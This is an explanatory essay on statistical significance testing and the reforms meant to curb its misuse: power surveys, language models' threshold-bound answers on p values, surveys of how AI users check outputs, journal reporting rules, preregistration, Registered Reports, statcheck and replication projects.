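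### Low power as a second test

Researchers need significant results, but many have run experiments with a poor chance of producing them. In Cohen's 1962 survey, the median power (the chance of getting a significant result when the effect is real) was 46% for a medium-sized effect. A quarter of a century later, Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer examined the successor to the journal Cohen had studied and found that the median had fallen to 37%. Researchers had started to use stricter significance levels when they ran several tests, which protects against false alarms but lowers power unless the sample grows. Only 2 of the 64 reports in the later survey mentioned power.

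Later surveys found much the same. In 3,801 articles on psychology and cognitive neuroscience from 2011 to 2014, the median power for medium effects was 44%. The surveys define a medium effect differently, so differences between their results mean little, but none suggests that Cohen's warning changed how researchers planned their experiments. Many researchers don't notice the problem. Guilford's textbook had called power "too difficult to discuss". When Bakker and colleagues asked 214 authors about the power of various research designs, 89% overestimated it.

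Gigerenzer argues that players of a game wouldn't act so consistently against their own interests. But small, weak studies can be a good strategy, as he acknowledges. Suppose a researcher can recruit 200 people, and can either run one study with all of them or five separate studies with 40 each, always comparing two equal groups at the 5% level. A standard power calculation gives these chances of a significant result in the predicted direction:

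| True difference between the groups | One study of 200: chance of success | Five studies of 40: chance of at least one success | Five studies of 40: average number of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 12% | 0.1 |
| 0.2 standard deviations (small) | 29% | 37% | 0.4 |
| 0.5 standard deviations (medium) | 94% | 87% | 1.7 |

If the effect is small or absent, splitting one large study into five small ones raises the chance of getting at least one significant result. If the effect is medium, the single large study is more likely to give at least one, but the five small studies give nearly twice as many on average. A researcher whose employer counts papers therefore often has reason to prefer the small studies, provided that the failures can go unpublished. So low power is much weaker evidence against the game explanation than it first seems.

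Gigerenzer doubts that most researchers reason this way, given how seldom they think about power. But small studies can persist without that reasoning. Someone who runs them and gets published will probably keep running them, and students will copy a successful supervisor. Smaldino and McElreath have simulated how poor methods can spread among laboratories without anyone intending it. Researchers could be following a good strategy for getting published while sincerely believing in the ritual.

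Some of the practices researchers admit to do look like deliberate gaming. John, Loewenstein and Prelec anonymously surveyed 2,155 American psychologists about questionable practices. Gigerenzer reports that, among those who had an incentive to be honest, 58% said they had collected more data after checking whether the results were significant, and 23% said they had rounded down a p value, for instance by reporting .054 as less than .05. A researcher might collect more data in good faith, not knowing that doing so after checking the results raises the false alarm rate. Rounding .054 down is harder to excuse, because the only reason to do it is to get under the threshold.

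### The same questions put to language models

In *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025) tested whether language models treat p values the way researchers do, using questions that McShane and Gal had earlier put to researchers. "Dichotomania" is the habit of treating results on either side of a significance threshold as different in kind. A language model has no publication record to protect, so if it treats p values as researchers do, it probably learned to do so from what researchers wrote.

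In one question, respondents read about a trial in which 52% of patients recovered on drug A and 44% on drug B. They then chose whether a new patient was more likely to recover on A, more likely on B, equally likely on either, or whether this could not be determined. The researchers varied only the p value. If nothing else is known about the drugs, the probability that A is better is about 1 − p/2, which is 97.55% at p = .049 and 97.45% at p = .051, a difference too small to justify changing an answer.

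Most of the models did. The team asked each one 100 times in each version. Some versions included a principle from the American Statistical Association's guidance, which warns against basing conclusions only on "whether a p-value passes a specific threshold". The table shows how often some of the models chose drug A.

| Model | p = .049 | p = .051 | p = .049, with the principle | p = .051, with the principle |
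|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 100 | 31 | 99 | 10 |
| ChatGPT 4o Mini | 100 | 99 | 100 | 13 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 0 | 55 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100 | 100 | 100 | 17 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 0 | 100 | 37 |

A cautious statistician might say that one trial can't determine which drug is better, but that answer is as defensible at p = .049 as at .051. ChatGPT 4o Mini looks sensible in the second column, but its answers changed abruptly near .10, the other common threshold. It chose drug A 18 times out of 100 at p = .099 and never at .101.

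Quoting the official guidance made most of these models worse. The threshold affected the answers of Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest and oldest Claude model in the study, only after the researchers added an instruction not to rely on thresholds. With the same principle in the prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro stopped choosing drug A even at p = .01. McShane and colleagues suggest that the guidance may have drawn the models' attention to p values and thresholds. o3-mini, a reasoning model from January 2025, was the exception and improved somewhat.

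Another of their questions required no inference. It gave the average survival of two groups of patients, 8.2 months and 7.5 months, and asked the models which was greater. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right every time when the p value given was .049 and never when it was .051. When the answer options began with "Speaking only of the subjects who took part in this particular study", it was right every time. Human researchers had also done much worse when the p value was above .05, but the same phrase had made little difference to them. Both the models and people generally did better when asked which drug to recommend.

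Two studies can have p values on opposite sides of a threshold without conflicting. Kellogg Insight's *When AI Thinks Too Much Like a Human* gives McShane's example of a first study with p = .005 and a replication with p = .19. If the two studies are equally precise and their effects point the same way, a test of the difference between them gives a p value of about .29, so there is little reason to think they disagree.

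Models do much better when the task is to reject a false statement. Weise, Stenzhorn and Wagenpfeil (2025), in *Better ask ChatGPT?!*, gave GPT-4 and two Llama models 26 misinterpretations taken from Greenland and colleagues. The models rejected 97% of them when the researchers explained the context in the prompt and 73% when they only asked whether the statement was true. GPT-4 rejected 25 of the 26 with the better prompt. Yet in the drug question, ChatGPT 4 went from choosing drug A 100 times to choosing it once when the p value crossed .05. Evidently a model can recognise a wrong definition and still make the mistake when it uses a p value, and the same could be true of the academics who did well on Oakes's quiz.

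*Classifying 25 Misinterpretations of Statistical Tests* (2026) found a similar gap between verdicts and explanations. Six set-ups of language models rejected most of the false statements, and some made no errors when given the statements one at a time. But their explanations often introduced new fallacies, including ritual reliance on thresholds.

Results from 2024 are a poor guide to current models, which can handle an ordinary test quite well. Staudt (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Statistical Software?*, gave seven models data on scooter riding and knee pain in 134 Swiss schoolchildren. ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right test, counted the children correctly and interpreted the result sensibly. They got p = .07 where the statistical software gave .12, because they left out a correction for small tables that the software applied. Staudt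 marked this as an error, though many statisticians would accept either version. The study used only one data set, so it can't show whether these models would still change their answer when p moves from .049 to .051.

### What AI users say about their own checking

Surveys of AI users mostly ask whether people check, and the results aren't encouraging. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it, and an EY survey in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified AI-generated content. Such figures depend heavily on the wording of the question, since someone who checks nearly everything but let one email through last week has also relied on unverified output.

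Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, around the turn of 2025. They asked about hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by a language model. About two thirds of the users had come across one. 49% of users said their trust hadn't changed, while 31% reported a significant loss of trust. Some said they adjusted their trust to the stakes. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%," but put the figure at 70–80% for things that had to be correct.

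This may be sensible, but people can only report the errors they noticed. More than half of those who had encountered a hallucination said they recognised it by the poor quality of the content. They wouldn't recognise a well-written false answer that way. One participant could have honestly reported no problems until the survey showed an example of a hallucination. The participant then became worried and recalled having had many texts summarised.

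"Checking" can also mean anything from skimming an answer to looking up every source. Suppose one user reads every output but catches only 10% of the faulty ones, while another examines a random third of the outputs and catches 90% of the faulty ones in that third. Only the first can truthfully say "I always check", but the second catches three times as many faulty outputs. The gap would be wider if the second user examined the riskiest third instead of a random one.

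Asking people how confident they are doesn't help much, since many of the obstetrics residents, and many of the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me*, were confident but wrong. Records of what reviewers open and change are better evidence of effort than their own accounts.

None of these surveys includes a question for AI users, like the one Oakes asked psychologists, about what follows when an output passes the check. A researcher could ask reviewers how many of 100 faulty outputs they would expect to stop, then plant some to find out. A reviewer who expects to stop 90 and stops 40 trusts the check too much, and better feedback might help. Feedback is less likely to help a reviewer who expects to stop 40 and signs everything off because the job requires a signature, since that reviewer already knows the check is weak.

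## Before-and-after studies of rules on what researchers must report

Journal editors can make authors report results differently whether or not the authors understand p values. From the 1980s on, several editors introduced rules to do this, and researchers later compared articles published before and after the rules.

Most of these editors wanted confidence intervals. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026), a review of ten years of statistical reform, uses an invented trial to explain what an interval adds. A school district gives a reading app to 100 pupils and compares them with 100 others. It decided beforehand that a gain below 0.2 standard deviations wouldn't justify the cost. The pupils with the app score 0.3 standard deviations higher, with p = .034 and a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.58.

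An author can comply with the rule by printing that interval and checking only whether it includes zero, which repeats the significance test. An author who considers the whole interval will see that the true gain could be well above or well below 0.2, so the trial hasn't settled whether the district should buy the app.

### Rothman's instructions to epidemiologists

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman became assistant editor of the *American Journal of Public Health* in 1984 and told authors in revision letters to remove "all references to statistical hypothesis testing and statistical significance". *Should Psychology Abandon p Values and Teach CIs Instead?* (Fidler, 2006) describes the effect, which Fidler and her colleagues measured in 594 of the journal's articles from 1982 to 2000. The share that relied on p values alone fell from 63% in 1982 to about 5% in 1986, and the share with confidence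 intervals rose from 10% to 54%.

If both percentages cover the same articles, the share with neither rose from about 27% to about 41%. Many authors apparently removed their p values without replacing them.

Rothman later founded the journal *Epidemiology*, in 1990, and wrote more bluntly about significance tests there: "In Epidemiology, we do not publish them at all." By 2000 more than 90% of its articles reported confidence intervals and none reported a p value. But at both journals very few authors referred to their intervals when they discussed the results. Authors had changed the numbers in their tables but, judging from the text, drew conclusions much as before.

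*There's Life Beyond .05*, an article published by the Association for Psychological Science (APS), takes the success of the journal *Epidemiology* as proof that science doesn't need significance tests. That success does prove that a good journal can do without printing them, but it's harder to tell whether the researchers who published there still relied on them in their own thinking.

Rothman had a lot of help. Other leading medical journals adopted similar policies in the mid-1980s, and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors endorsed them. Statisticians quickly wrote a textbook on confidence intervals that came with software. Fidler reports that by 2003 about 85% of articles in ten leading medical journals reported confidence intervals. Psychologists had no comparable textbooks until the 2000s.

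Seeing intervals can improve reasoning, at least among beginners. Fidler gave ecology students results from a weak study that had found a sizeable but nonsignificant effect. When the results were presented as a significance test, 24 of 55 students took them as evidence of no effect, compared with 10 of 55 when they were presented as an interval. Students in later experiments misread intervals in other ways, however. Rothman's authors may have needed instructions on how to use intervals as well as to report them.

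### Loftus's encouragement and the psychologists' manual

The psychologist Geoffrey Loftus disliked significance testing as much as Rothman did. Cumming, another psychologist who campaigned for intervals, quotes his 1991 remark that he could hardly imagine "a less insightful means of transiting from data to conclusions". When Loftus edited *Memory & Cognition* in the mid-1990s, he encouraged authors, but did not require them, to drop the tests and present figures with error bars, which show the uncertainty around each average.

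An evaluation that Fidler cites covered 696 of the journal's articles from before, during and after Loftus's editorship. The share with error bars rose to 47% under Loftus and then declined. While he was editor, nearly all authors still used significance tests, and they rarely used the error bars to interpret their results. The evaluators also emailed authors whose papers he had accepted. Some supported his policy but remained attached to the usual methods. According to *There's Life Beyond .05*, later editors returned to significance testing.

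That decline is good evidence that Loftus caused the rise, since a general fashion for error bars would probably have continued without him. It also suggests that few authors had come to find the bars useful. The evaluators also looked at 309 articles in other psychology journals and saw little sign of his influence. An author who wrote one paper for Loftus would probably send the next to an editor who expected p values.

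The American Psychological Association had much wider reach than one editor. In 1996 it appointed a task force on statistical inference, which some psychologists hoped would recommend a ban on significance tests. In its 1999 report, the task force declined to do so. It conceded that a ban might stop some abuses but thought the tests were useful in enough cases to keep them. The task force's guidelines and the association's revised publication manual of 2001 encouraged authors to report more than a p value, but Fidler judged in 2006 that neither had had much effect.

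A year later, the APS's *Get your facts straight* was more hopeful, suggesting that the reformers' efforts "may be paying off", based on a study of ten leading psychology journals. The share of articles with confidence intervals rose from 4% in 1998 to 11% in 2005–06, and the share with error bars in a figure rose from 11% to 38%. Still, about nine articles in ten had no interval seven years after the task force reported. At Rothman's journal, the share of articles with intervals had risen by 44 percentage points in four years. Rothman could withhold publication, whereas the manual let individual editors decide how much to insist.

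### The 2015 ban on inferential statistics

In February 2015 David Trafimow and Michael Marks, the editors of *Basic and Applied Social Psychology*, banned p values and confidence intervals. Rhodes (2015) explains in *Liberating, or locking away, our best tools?* that authors could still submit papers containing significance tests, but had to remove every trace of them before publication. The editors would decide on Bayesian analyses case by case. They required good descriptive statistics, including effect sizes, and encouraged larger samples than psychologists usually collect.

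Trafimow and Marks based their case on the misreadings that the quizzes had found. A p value doesn't give the probability of the null hypothesis, so they saw little justification for rejecting a hypothesis because p is below .05. They had a similar objection to confidence intervals. Bayesian methods do give probabilities for hypotheses, but the editors objected that these methods often start from a number somebody made up for lack of information. Trafimow said he would rather have no inferential statistics than invalid ones. He and Marks expected authors to think more creatively and submit better work once they were free of the "stultified structure" of significance testing.

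After a year of reading the results, the psychologist Daniel Lakens argued in a blog post that the editors had never addressed the purpose of p values, which is to limit how often researchers claim effects that don't exist. In one article, the researchers treated a difference of 0.36 standard deviations as an effect and another, below 0.29, as no effect. With 82 people in three groups, the first difference had a p value of about .2. The researchers were still sorting results into effects and non-effects, but no longer with a stated cut-off.

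Another article reported that people with a certain belief about willpower had a higher body mass index. Lakens worked out that p was .026, but this was one of ten correlations. If there were no real relationships, ten independent tests would produce at least one p value that low 23% of the time.

Lakens exaggerated in places. He wrote that the journal had banned authors from giving the number of people in each group, then admitted in the comments that it hadn't, although many papers left the number out. He also praised some of the articles. One reported eight studies with planned statistical power and an average difference of 0.05 standard deviations, from which its authors concluded that any effect was tiny. They reasoned well, and he thought the ban had made their paper neither better nor worse.

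*Assessing the Statistical Analyses Used in Basic and Applied Social Psychology* (Fricker, Burke and colleagues, 2019) reviewed all 31 articles that the journal published in 2016. Seven of them reported 64 differences between groups, measured in standard deviations, and the reviewers calculated approximate p values using the sample sizes. Half of the differences weren't significant at the 5% level, including 20 of the 29 that psychologists would conventionally call small.

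Authors often described such results carefully at first and then overstated them in the conclusion or the title. One study tested whether reading about a protest affects people's belief in justice differently depending on whether they identify with the protesters. The estimated difference was 0.10 with a standard error of 0.08, which implies a 95% interval from about −0.06 to 0.26. The data were compatible with a difference in either direction, but the title stated the difference as a fact. Few readers would have noticed, because most of the articles didn't give the information needed to work out an interval.

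Fricker and colleagues suspect that some authors ran the usual significance tests and then deleted them, because most first descriptions of an effect agreed with what a test at the 5% threshold would have shown. If so, the ritual continued after the ban, but readers could no longer see it. One article reported a "c-value", which the reviewers recognised as a p value calculated by resampling the data.

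The reviewers judged overstatement mainly by the 5% threshold, the standard the editors had rejected. This matters little for results like the protest study, which are inconclusive by any standard. A bigger problem is that the reviewers didn't examine articles from before the ban. Psychologists who use p values overstate results too, so the review can't establish that the ban made matters worse. Lakens thought it had, but he gave no count. The review does establish that removing p values didn't produce the careful thinking Trafimow and Marks had hoped for.

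A reader of Lakens's post concluded instead that the ban had exposed how much researchers relied on a procedure they misunderstood in place of critical thinking. A company that abolishes an empty approval step for AI outputs could discover the same about its staff if they have no other way to judge the outputs.

### The campaign against "statistically significant"

The American Statistical Association's 2016 statement was advisory and warned against relying only on a threshold. Three years later, Wasserstein and two co-editors introduced 43 articles on the subject in *The American Statistician*. They wrote that the 2016 statement had stopped just short of telling researchers to abandon the term "statistically significant", and added, "We take that step here." Some 800 scientists signed a similar appeal in *Nature*.

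The campaigners wanted researchers to report p on a continuous scale, without a cut-off. They weren't asking for another ban on p values. Authors would then have less reason to hide results that just miss .05. *The earth is flat (p > 0.05)*, an earlier argument for the same change, argues that "non-automated informed judgment" has to replace the threshold, whatever method researchers use. Bakan had said much the same in 1966.

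In 2018, dozens of critics had instead proposed a stricter threshold of p < .005 for claims of new discoveries. Patra and Jha explain the reasoning with the Bayes factor, which measures how strongly data favour one hypothesis over another. Under fairly general assumptions, a result with p = .05 favours an effect over no effect by at most about 2.5 to 1, and one with p = .005 by at most about 14 to 1. If the two were equally likely beforehand, the probability of no effect is still at least 29% at p = .05 and about 7% at p = .005. Lakens and others replied that no single threshold suits every study, and that researchers should justify theirs by the consequences of false positives and false negatives, as Neyman and Pearson had wanted.

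Other critics thought that removing thresholds would remove the protection they offer. The *New England Journal of Medicine* kept thresholds in its new rules of July 2019 because doctors and regulators have to decide which treatments to use. Under these rules, authors who test many outcomes without a planned correction may not print p values for the secondary ones. They must give intervals instead, with a warning that the conclusions may not be reproducible. Mayo (2019), in *The NEJM Issues New Guidelines on Statistical Reporting*, welcomed the rules as a sign that the campaign against thresholds had backfired, but she objected to their leniency toward intervals because an uncorrected interval is as misleading as an uncorrected p value.

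This reporting rule is unusual because authors can't satisfy it by rewording the paper. To report a p value for a secondary outcome, they must have planned the correction before analysing the trial.

Many people mistook the 2019 editorial for the association's official policy, even Rothman, who accepts a correction on this point in *Authors’ Reply* (Stang and Rothman, 2024). Partly to clear up the confusion, the association's president convened a task force, which affirmed in 2021 that p values and significance tests are valuable when researchers apply and interpret them properly. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) reviews the reforms proposed in 2019 and defends the p value, arguing that critics confuse it with the probability of replication and then criticize it for measuring that probability poorly.

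### The newest counts

Researchers in biomedicine report more p values than ever. Patra and Jha cite a 2026 preprint, based on a search of millions of articles, in which the share of full texts with at least one p value rose from 5% in 1990 to 53% in 2025. In every year since 1998, between 94% and 98% of the articles with p values included one at or below .05. The campaigners' request for exact p values instead of "p < .05" also made no visible difference. The share of p values in abstracts that were exact rose from 18% in 1990 to 51% in 2015, the year before the association's statement, and was 50% in 2025.

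The 94–98% figure is a poor measure of practice, although Patra and Jha treat it as a sign that practice has hardly changed. The median number of p values per full text rose from two to seven. If each p value independently had an even chance of being significant, at least one would be significant in 75% of articles with two p values and 99% of articles with seven. Researchers could therefore report many more of their nonsignificant results without changing the figure.

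Counts of wording are more informative. Stang and Schmidt (2022), in *Reporting of Statistical Inference in Abstracts of Major Cancer Journals*, found that most abstracts from 2016 to 2020 included confidence intervals, but 24% of those that drew a statistical inference offered only the word "significant" or "nonsignificant", with no number. In HIV and AIDS journals, *Statistical inference and effect measures in abstracts of major HIV and AIDS* found intervals in 52% of such abstracts from 2017 to 2022, and just over half still used the language of significance. *p‐Values Are Not Evidence* examined 130 articles from 1999, 2009 and 2019 and found that "p < 0.05" became less common in only two of the five journals. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a guide for authors, counts 867,449 uses of "statistically significant" in one publisher's journals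 since 2020, but without the number of articles or a figure for earlier years, this count can't show a trend.

P values have improved more than the way authors write about them. *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?* examined 240,355 psychology articles from 2004 to 2024 and found that the typical study now reports much stronger p values, with fewer between .01 and .05, a range in which results have replicated much less often. *Trends in the Distribution of P Values in Epidemiology Journals* attributes a similar shift in epidemiology to higher statistical power rather than to less p-hacking. Bigger studies would be a gain, but neither the 2016 statement nor the 2019 campaign is an obvious cause, because neither was mainly about sample size.

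### Whether the rules caused the changes

Most of these studies follow one journal through time and have no comparison journal, so a general trend can look like the effect of a rule. In the health journals covered by *The null hypothesis significance test in health sciences research (1995-2006)*, for example, the share of articles that relied on p values alone fell from 41% to 21% in ten years, or about two percentage points a year. The change at Rothman's journal was more than fourteen points a year, which is too fast for such a trend to explain, even allowing for the different decade. The psychologists' rise from 4% to 11% is slow enough that it might have happened without the task force.

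A rule can also change who submits. Suppose 100 authors send papers to a journal and 10 of them use intervals. A new editor demands intervals, and 80 of the other 90 authors go elsewhere. Of the 20 who remain, 10 use intervals, so the journal's share has risen from 10% to 50% even though no author has changed what they report. The first authors to get Rothman's letters had already submitted their papers, so many of them must have changed what they wrote. *Epidemiology* announced its policy openly, so its authors may simply have been people who agreed with him.

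Neither problem affects the most important finding, that very few authors discussed their intervals. If sympathetic authors were more likely to submit, they should also have been more likely to discuss them.

### Measuring reasoning instead of wording

Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles that discussed a nonsignificant result, published in ten psychology journals in 2009, 2015 and 2021. They estimate that 76–85% of such articles mistakenly treated the result as showing no effect. Only 4–8% explicitly raised the possibility that the study had missed a real effect.

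Murphy and colleagues had predicted an improvement over the period and didn't detect one. By their own argument, not detecting a change doesn't prove that there was none, but the mistake clearly persisted after the 2016 statement. They coded strictly, counting phrases such as "the groups were similar" as errors and picking the most revealing statement when an article contained several. Earlier studies with more lenient rules found lower error rates, so the rate itself is open to dispute. The comparison between years is more reliable because the coders used the same rules throughout and didn't know when an article had appeared.

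None of the 599 articles stated the smallest effect that would have mattered. An author who hasn't decided this can't say whether an interval rules out every effect large enough to matter, as the school district could for its app.

A reporting rule has restored scrutiny if authors' conclusions depend on the evidence in a way they didn't before. To test this, coders could rate how confident each article's conclusion is without seeing the statistics, and the ratings could then be compared with the widths of the confidence intervals. Wide intervals should go with cautious conclusions if authors are using them, but if authors are only printing them, every result with p below .05 will be stated with much the same confidence. Editors could also send reviewers manuscripts with a deliberately overstated conclusion, before and after a new rule, and count how many object.

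Reviewers of AI outputs could likewise comply with a rule without catching more faults. Suppose a company requires them to write a sentence justifying each approval. Within a week, every approval might include one, while reviewers still caught 10% of the faults. To test whether the rule helped, the company would have to plant similar faults before and after introducing it. Preferably, it would introduce the rule in one team while another carried on as usual.

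## Studies of reforms that fix the test in advance or let outsiders repeat it

Researchers who must report a confidence interval can still look through the data first and choose which result to report. Other reformers tried to give studies a real chance of failing by asking researchers to name their test before they knew the result, or to share enough material for others to repeat the work.

Suppose a company tests a useless drug and measures ten unrelated outcomes. Each outcome has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit, so the chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22%. If the company has to name a single outcome beforehand, the chance drops to 2.5%. An outsider who repeats the trial with new patients and tests only the outcome the company reported also has a 2.5% chance of finding a significant benefit.

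A reviewer of AI outputs can do something similar by working out roughly what a correct answer should look like before reading the model's, or by asking a colleague to redo the task from scratch.

### Registration of heart trials

ClinicalTrials.gov is a public US register of trials, set up in response to a 1997 law. Researchers who enter a trial must state its primary outcome, the measure used to judge whether the treatment worked. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%). Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none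 of the earlier ones.

In 12 of the 25 later trials, another cardiovascular measure improved significantly. If the researchers had been free to present that measure as the main one, they could have claimed success in 12 to 14 of the trials, or 48–56%. That is close to the earlier rate of 57%, which hints that the earlier researchers might have picked their main measure this way. Seven of the 30 earlier papers didn't specify which outcome was primary.

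But many things changed around 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin say that their design can't show what caused the decline. They could rule out a shift from placebos to active treatments as the comparison, since the share of trials using a placebo was similar before 2000 (60%) and afterwards (64%). Another possible explanation, which they couldn't rule out, is that better routine care had left less room for any new treatment to help.

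The trials also differed in what they measured. Going by the outcomes that Kaplan and Irvin list, 16 of the 30 earlier trials had a primary outcome such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, which is usually easier to change than the number of deaths or heart attacks. Only 4 of the 25 later trials did. But the decline also appears among trials that counted deaths, strokes, heart attacks and similar events, where 7 of 14 found a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 did afterwards.

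Timing is a bigger problem for the idea that registration caused the decline. ClinicalTrials.gov opened to the public in 2000, and 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before then. Their researchers can't have used it before starting work, though they may have registered before they saw the results. Registration probably explains less of the decline than the figures suggest, and generally tighter standards for large trials may explain more.

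### Registered Reports

A journal that publishes Registered Reports sends the research question and methods to reviewers before the results exist. If the editor accepts the plan, the journal promises to publish the article whatever the researchers find. Editors then cannot favour significant results, and authors have much less reason to manufacture them.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the Registered Reports.

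Researchers may choose Registered Reports for ideas they doubt, such as a famous finding they expect not to hold up. This could help explain why only 44% of those results are positive, but it can't explain the 96% in ordinary papers. Even if ordinary researchers tested only true hypotheses, and every study had 90% power, only 90% of the results would be positive. Surveys in psychology have found average power of about half that level for medium-sized effects. The 44% is much easier to believe, because researchers with 90% power and a 5% false alarm rate would get that share if about 46% of their hypotheses were true.

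Preregistration in general seems to make less difference. Schäfer and Schwarz reported in 2019 that 64% of results were positive in preregistered psychology publications, some of them Registered Reports, compared with 79% in those without preregistration. They chose their articles differently from Scheel and colleagues, so the two gaps aren't strictly comparable.

### Plans that don't bind

Usually nobody reviews the plan in ordinary preregistration. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, examined every article that *Psychological Science* published with a "Preregistered" badge between February 2015 and November 2017. Authors got the badge by declaring that a plan existed in a public archive.

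The 23 articles had 38 plans, and Claesen and colleagues had to exclude 11 before comparing any. For four, they couldn't identify the final plan or find it in a proper archive. The other seven lacked basic details, and six of those didn't include a statistical analysis, the part that most needs setting in advance.

Of the 27 studies that remained, two followed their plans completely and one disclosed every departure. The other 24 (89%) had at least one departure that the article didn't fully disclose. The most common of these were in the statistical analysis (13 studies) and the rules for excluding participants (12 studies). A researcher can change either to push a p value below .05.

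The 89% includes very different kinds of departure, because the coders counted small discrepancies and even typing errors. But they recorded no departure when a vague plan was compatible with the article, which favoured authors who had committed to less. Some departures are harmless or even useful. For example, one team planned to test 80 children, recruited an extra one by mistake and said so. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that preregistration is not necessary for statistical rigour and does not guarantee it, since a researcher can register an unsuitable test and follow the plan faithfully.

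More recent articles may be slightly better. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that four manuscripts, or 28% of those assessed, either followed their plans or disclosed every departure, compared with 3 of 27, or 11%, in the study by Claesen and colleagues. Both samples are small.

Klonsky (2024), in *Campbell's Law Explains the Replication Crisis*, thinks psychologists are repeating the mistake they made with p values. Campbell's law holds that the more people use an indicator to make decisions, the more they will distort it. In one of his examples, a hypothesis is useful because the researcher states it before seeing the data, but once editors came to prefer articles with hypotheses, many authors wrote theirs afterwards. Klonsky expects preregistration badges to tempt researchers into registering "plans" after they know the results, which outsiders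 would find nearly impossible to detect.

He also describes how the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* came to expect several studies in each article. By 2016, 92% of its articles had more than one. Yet when a large project tried to repeat studies from three leading psychology journals, this one had the lowest success rate, at 23%, even though the extra studies should have made its findings more reliable. The project sampled articles from 2008, not 2016, but the journal already favoured articles with several studies by then.

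So far, most of the evidence for Klonsky's prediction shows that researchers are careless with their plans and don't report changes. There is much less evidence that they write the plans after seeing the results.

### The retracted paper on high replicability

In November 2023, *Nature Human Behaviour* published "High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable", the result of a six-year project. One of its authors, Brian Nosek, was executive director of the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes preregistration and provides the badges that journals award. In *the reforms are working*, the center presented the paper as evidence that rigorous methods could make findings replicable even in complex social systems.

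The journal retracted it ten months later. The editors' *Retraction Note* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2024) explains that the authors had said they preregistered the project's measures and analyses, but they had not preregistered the ones supporting the claim in the title. The editors also concluded that the authors had chosen measures and analyses with knowledge of the data. All the authors agreed to the retraction because of the incorrect statements about preregistration, but they disputed the other concerns.

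When the journal asked Jessica Hullman to review the case, she could find only a handful of the preregistration plans for the project's pilot studies, although the paper claimed that the pilots were preregistered (*Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, 2024). The paper's calculations sometimes treated the pilots as the "original discoveries" and sometimes the later studies, so she couldn't tell whether the replication rate was high. Two peer reviewers had complained about the missing information on the pilots before publication.

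A reader commenting on *of course its preregistered just give me a sec (2023)*, an earlier post on the same blog, suggested that reviewers felt less need to look up the actual preregistration because of the reputation of authors like Nosek. This is a guess, but if it is right, it is a clear case of procedural trust.

The statistician Andrew Gelman replied to Hullman that many published papers have similar faults and that this one had been held to a higher standard. He thinks preregistration can improve good science but can't fix bad science. Hullman now advises against trusting anyone who says solid science is "as easy as adopting a few simple rituals".

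Still, the critics could prove their case because the project's files were public. Without the registration and shared files, the faults would probably have gone unnoticed.

Preregistration is already a formality wherever a journal awards a badge for having a plan and nobody compares the plan with the article. It still has some value there, because a sceptical reader can compare them later. Registered Reports are harder to reduce to a formality, because reviewers have to read the plan before anyone knows the results.

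### Software that recalculates p values

Outsiders can repeat part of a study with much less work by redoing its arithmetic. Psychologists usually report a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size) and a p value, which can be calculated from the other two. If an author writes "t(38) = 2.00, p = .04", a computer can work out that p should be .053. A free program called statcheck does this automatically.

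*The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985-2013)* applied statcheck to more than 250,000 p values from eight major journals. Half of the papers with significance tests contained at least one p value that didn't match its test statistic. In one paper in eight, the mismatch was large enough that it may have affected the conclusion.

Two psychology journals later began to run statcheck during peer review. *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline* compared them with two similar journals that didn't, using more than 7,000 articles from before and after the change. Mismatches decreased considerably faster at the journals with statcheck, including those that put a result on the wrong side of .05. This is better evidence than the before-and-after counts for Rothman's rules, because the comparison journals show how mismatches would have changed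 without statcheck. But the journals weren't randomly assigned, and editors who adopt statcheck may be stricter in other ways too.

Statcheck checks whether a p value matches its test statistic, so an author can't get past it by rewording the paper. But passing doesn't mean much, because a researcher who tried ten outcomes and reported the best one will pass if the arithmetic is right. Statcheck also can't handle p values corrected for multiple tests, so it may flag a paper that made the correction and pass one that wrongly left it out.

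### Repeating whole studies

In 2015 a large group of researchers reported their attempts to repeat 100 psychology studies. According to Claesen and colleagues, 97 of the original studies had significant results but only 36 of the repeats did, and the average effect was half as large. A 2018 project repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. It succeeded with 13, again with effects half the size, according to a summary by Nosek quoted in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Science Experiments in Nature and Science*. In cancer biology, the New York Times (2026) reports that fewer than half of the results held up when researchers repeated 50 experiments on animals and human cells.

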